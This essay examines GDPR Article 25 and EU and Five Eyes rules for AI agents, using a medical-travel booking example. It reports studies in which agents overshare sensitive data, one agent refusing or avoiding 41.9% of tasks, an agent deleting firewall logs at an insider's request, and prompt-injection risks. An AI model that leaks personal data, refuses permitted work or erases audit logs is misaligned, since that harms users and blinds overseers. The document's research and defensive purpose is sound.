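Article 25 of the GDPR sets out a duty called data protection by design and by default. It builds on the idea that a company doesn't have to guard personal data in a log if it never collects that data. The duty falls on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, rather than on a processor, which handles data for the controller and on its instructions.

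### What Article 25 requires, and when

*Controller and processor*, the GDPR chapter that contains Article 25, requires the controller to plan safeguards while choosing the means of processing, such as the architecture and the suppliers, and to keep them working during the processing itself. These safeguards must put the GDPR's data protection principles into effect. Two of these principles matter especially for agents. Purpose limitation means collecting data for a stated purpose and not reusing it for an incompatible one. Data minimisation means using only the data that the purpose requires. Under the "by default" part of the duty, a system must meet this standard before anyone changes a setting.

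Article 25 leaves the choice of technology to the controller, who has to weigh the risk to people, the cost, the state of the art, and the nature, scope, context and purpose of the processing. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) explain how these factors work. A controller may choose the cheaper of two effective measures, but can't use cost as a reason to have none. The relevant risk is to the people whose data the controller uses, not to the controller's business.

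The state of the art changes with the market, so a controller that doesn't update its safeguards can fall out of compliance. The Board cites a German court decision that could be a basis for placing the state of the art between scientific research and generally accepted practice. On that view, FIDES was not the state of the art when it was only a research design, but Microsoft's release of it as an experimental feature in 2026 brought it closer. A regulator would still struggle to fault a company for avoiding an experimental feature. If the feature matures, however, a company whose agents handle medical records may need a good reason for using neither FIDES nor something equally effective.

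### Booking a trip for surgery

Suppose a travel company runs an agent that arranges treatment abroad, and Ines asks it to organise a trip for knee surgery. The agent checks her calendar, agrees a date with a clinic and buys a flight. Each service needs different data:

| Service | Data it needs | Data it doesn't need | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | The range of dates to check | The diagnosis, the flight price | Processor if it works for the travel company; otherwise often a controller |
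| Clinic | Identity, contact details, relevant medical history, possible dates | Other appointments, the airline payment | Controller |
| Airline | Passenger and travel document details, flight, payment | The clinic's name, the diagnosis | Controller |
| Language model host | The text needed for the current step | The full calendar and medical file | Usually a processor |

The calendar should return only the days when Ines is free. The agent does not need to read what she is doing on the other days.

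The travel company is a controller because it decides to offer the service and to use an agent for it. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) recommends working out the other roles by imagining that a human assistant or an ordinary travel agency did the same job. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in EU institutions, cites an example in its *Consultation on relationship with travel agency* where a travel agency, an airline and a hotel chain are separate controllers.

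Different arrangements can change these roles. An agency that uses data only on a client's instructions can be a processor, or what the EDPS calls the client's "extended arm". Companies that jointly decide how a shared booking platform will use data can be joint controllers, as in an example in dpc.bg's *The European Data Protection Board issued new guidelines*. If the model host reuses Ines's messages for its own purposes, such as training, it takes on a controller's duties for that use. An exchange-rate service that receives no personal data and can't link the request to her has no data protection role.

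These roles matter because Article 25 directly binds only controllers. The travel company must choose a suitable model host and remains responsible for what the host does on its behalf.

Which data are necessary can also change during the trip. The airline doesn't need to know about the surgery when it sells the ticket, but it may ask for proof that Ines is fit to fly home afterwards. If she needs a wheelchair, the agent can request one without naming the operation. Even that request may reveal something about her health, and the GDPR gives health data extra protection.

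The AEPD recommends applying data minimisation to each step as well as to the whole task. An agent doesn't need the recipient's name to check an email's grammar. To send the email, it needs the address but doesn't need to analyse the text. Without limits on the agent's memory, a record of Ines's surgery could influence a holiday booking a year later. The AEPD suggests separate memories for separate purposes, fixed deletion dates and a way to switch off long-term storage.

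Data minimisation limits processing to what the stated purpose requires, so a broad purpose weakens it. If the travel company's purpose is "arrange this trip", most of Ines's calendar is irrelevant, but if it is "help customers manage their lives", the company can argue that almost everything is relevant. *Tech futures*, a report from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists overly broad purposes and processing more data than a task needs among the new risks of agents.

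*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) suggests tying data minimisation to the task the user authorised instead of to a purpose the company defined. It also describes three unsolved problems: working out what data a request in ordinary language requires, keeping unnecessary data out of the model's context, and granting narrow access before anyone knows exactly what the agent will need.

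### How often agents share too much

Experiments suggest that agents often pass on unnecessary data even without an attacker. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three models 20 everyday requests that contained personal information, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office. They marked in advance which details each tool needed, then ran each request twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with explicit instructions and examples on limiting personal data.

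With ordinary instructions, 81% to 88% of tool calls included at least one unnecessary sensitive detail. When a user wanted to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's severe anxiety and panic attacks. The privacy instructions reduced the share of calls with unnecessary details from 81.5% to 36.0% for GPT-4o and from 87.5% to 50.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 81.0% to 76.2% for Llama 3.3. Developers have since replaced these models, and the researchers chose requests that invited oversharing, so the percentages don't describe current agents in everyday use.

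Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 newer agents on 117 scenarios in a simulated workspace with a calendar, a messenger, a to-do list and other applications. Each scenario specified what the agent's message had to include and what it had to leave out. On average, agents leaked something they should have withheld in 67.9% of scenarios. This figure overstates the risk in ordinary use, because the researchers used an automated search to find scenarios in which other agents leaked.

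The differences between agents are more informative because all of them faced the same scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although both usually included the required information. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8%, but it refused or avoided 41.9% of the tasks and leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted. A buyer who compares only completion rates or only leak rates could therefore choose badly.

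In a smaller test, two of the agents had to operate the applications themselves. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a colleague, Nora, a status update based on the to-do list. The agent sent all 12 items, including ones about a plumber, a vet and dry cleaning. A test that measured only task completion would count this as a success, because Nora received the update. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) similarly reports that most leaks happen on steps where the agent completes its task but tells the recipient too much.

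### Instructions compared with enforced limits

Goel and Gurevych also tried three sets of privacy instructions on three of their agents. One set required the agent to name the recipient and state what would be appropriate to tell that person before writing the message. For comparison, they had a separate model remove sensitive details from each finished message. This filter ran whatever the agent wrote, although its own judgement was still probabilistic.

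| Protection | Messages with a leak | Messages with all required information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 63.3% |
| Privacy instructions | 12.5% to 15.4% | About 79% to 86% |
| Separate filter | 10.2% | 22.5% |

The filter leaked least, although the researchers describe the instructions as strictly better. The filter didn't take the task into account, so it also removed details the recipient needed. The instructions were a much better compromise, but roughly one message in seven still contained a leak.

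Li and Xu built an enforced limit that has more information about what each tool needs. Their program intercepts a tool call and deletes, shortens or generalises unnecessary details before they leave. To measure the effect, they give each sensitive detail a privacy cost:

cost = sensitivity × exposure × necessity

Sensitivity ranges from 1 to 4. Exposure ranges from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data protection contract. Necessity is 0 if the tool needs the detail and 1 if it doesn't. For a weather request that contains a cancer hospital's name, street address and postcode, the total is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. Replacing all three with "New York, NY" reduces the total to 0, and the weather service can still give a useful forecast.

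Across 307 tool calls from three models, the program reduced the measured exposure of personal details by between 81% and 92%. The true reduction is smaller because the measure counts only details the program detects, and its standard version found fewer than half of the direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses. In a separate test of 20 complete tasks, 16 still worked. The other four were map requests, which failed because the program had removed addresses that the map service needed.

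Li and Xu only simulated the effect of instructions in their main comparison with rewriting, so that comparison is weak evidence about which works better. The two studies do suggest that a fixed limit works well when the developer knows what a tool needs, as with a weather service that needs only a city. It works less well for a message to a colleague, where the right content depends on the request and the relationship. In Ines's case, the company could limit the airline tool's fields to booking details, and use instructions and human review for messages to the clinic.

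Another option is to remove data before it reaches the main model. *Minim* (2026) describes a program on the user's side that suppressed 89.9% of sensitive content irrelevant to the task. This also protects the removed data from a later injection, because an attacker can't extract something that never entered the context. However, the program has to predict what the task will need, and a wrong prediction can remove essential information.

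### The Cyber Resilience Act

Article 25 often does not bind the company that writes an agent, because that company is not the controller. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, places design duties on manufacturers. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that a business supplies on the EU market and that can connect to a device or network. A commercial desktop agent or browser extension would normally qualify.

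The Act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed and the product needs in order to work. An agent offered only as a website generally falls outside the Act, although other EU security rules may apply. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially also generally falls outside it, which probably excludes many hobbyists' MCP servers. Organisations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties.

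Manufacturers must assess security risks and take them into account from planning through to maintenance. A product must have secure default settings, prevent unauthorised access, limit its attack surface and process only the data it needs, where the assessment shows that these requirements are relevant. Manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which is normally at least five years.

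The requirement that products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities is hard to apply to agents, because every agent developer knows that prompt injection sometimes works. A very strict reading could keep most agents off the market, while a looser one could let a manufacturer describe the weakness in its risk assessment and sell the agent anyway. Authorities will probably look for something in between, such as evidence that a successful injection can do little harm.

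The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents from 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties, including those on design, apply from 11 December 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the design duties improve products. The reporting duty would probably not have sped up the EchoLeak fix if it had applied, because nobody knew of any real attack.

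### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, published joint advice on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks into five categories and illustrates each with an invented case:

| Risk | The agencies' example |
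|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's broad access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions checked at start-up, so a compromised component can still use them later |
| Behaviour | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
| Structural | Connected agents overload the system, accept one another's errors and choose a malicious tool |
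| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered records hide the cause |

The categories overlap. The update agent could delete the logs only because it had write access across the file system, so its behaviour was dangerous partly because of its privileges.

The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks, expanding access in stages and requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive process needs an agent, since a simpler tool may be enough or the organisation may be able to drop the process.

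Starting small lets an organisation find mistakes while their consequences are small. But the agencies also tell organisations to use agents "only" for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Ines's booking agent would not qualify because it handles health data. Much of the rest of the guidance, such as its advice on approving high-stakes actions, makes sense only if some organisations use agents for riskier work anyway.

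The risk of a task can also change without anyone changing the agent. For example, a calendar assistant starts handling health information when a user adds a hospital appointment. An organisation therefore needs to review the data an agent can reach as well as the job it was meant to do.

Official advice also conflicts over the detailed logs that would help explain a decision like Nora's loan refusal. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend comprehensive logs, including prompts, tool calls and the agent's internal reasoning. The AEPD warns that such records can become detailed profiles of employees and customers. It suggests that shared components, such as the language model, keep almost no content, and that the controller keep what it needs in a separate log for each purpose.

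### Enforcement and its effects

No regulator appears to have fined a company under Article 25 for the design of an AI agent. In *AI'll get that* (2026), the ICO promised to monitor agents throughout 2026 and work with developers, but did not announce a penalty.

A 2018 Facebook breach involved a problem similar to those agents have. In December 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €251 million over the breach, including €240 million for failures under Article 25. Facebook had a feature that let users see how their profile looked to another person. Used with a video upload tool, the feature could produce an access token for that person's account. Attackers used this flaw to gain access to about 29 million accounts.

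The case shows that a regulator can use Article 25 to punish a company for a dangerous interaction between features. But it is poor evidence that the article makes products safer, because the duty was already in force when the breach happened and Meta fixed the flaw years before the fine. Likewise, the fixes to Copilot and Agentforce followed researchers' reports, not fines. Legal duties may have influenced design decisions that companies never made public, but there is little direct evidence of this.

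### The argument over design duties

The best reason for a design duty is that an early choice can remove a whole class of faults. If the airline tool has no free-text field and accepts only valid booking details, the agent can't send the airline a paragraph about Ines's surgery, whether by mistake or because of a prompt injection. Leaving the field out is easy before launch, but removing it later could break every process that relies on it. A later fix may also not reach everyone, as with the MCP revisions, where each improvement reached only those who upgraded.

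However, designers can't foresee everything, as the late arrival of MCP's rules for remote servers shows. That is a good argument against a single approval before launch, but a weaker one against Article 25 or the Cyber Resilience Act, because both impose duties that continue after launch.

Strict limits also make agents less useful, as happened with Goel and Gurevych's filter and with full enforcement in FIDES. If a secure agent can't do the job, employees may turn to an unapproved one with no protection. Article 25 allows for this concern because it requires measures that suit the risk, so a company can reasonably set stricter limits for medical records than for restaurant bookings.

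The European Data Protection Board lets controllers use either measurements or an explanation of the reasoning behind their assessment to show that their measures work. A company could therefore document its reasoning carefully while its agent still sends diagnoses to airlines. More specific rules would make this harder, but they could also keep requiring a defence after it proves weak. If a law had required Spotlighting in 2024, companies would have had to keep using it after adaptive attacks defeated it.

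Regulators could avoid both problems by asking for results instead of a particular technique. The travel company would test its agent on realistic bookings, count the unnecessary details each service received, and repeat the test whenever it changed the model or added a tool. It would also have to report how many bookings the agent completed, because an agent can avoid leaks by refusing every request. The Board's guidelines already allow such measurements, so authorities could ask for them without a new law.
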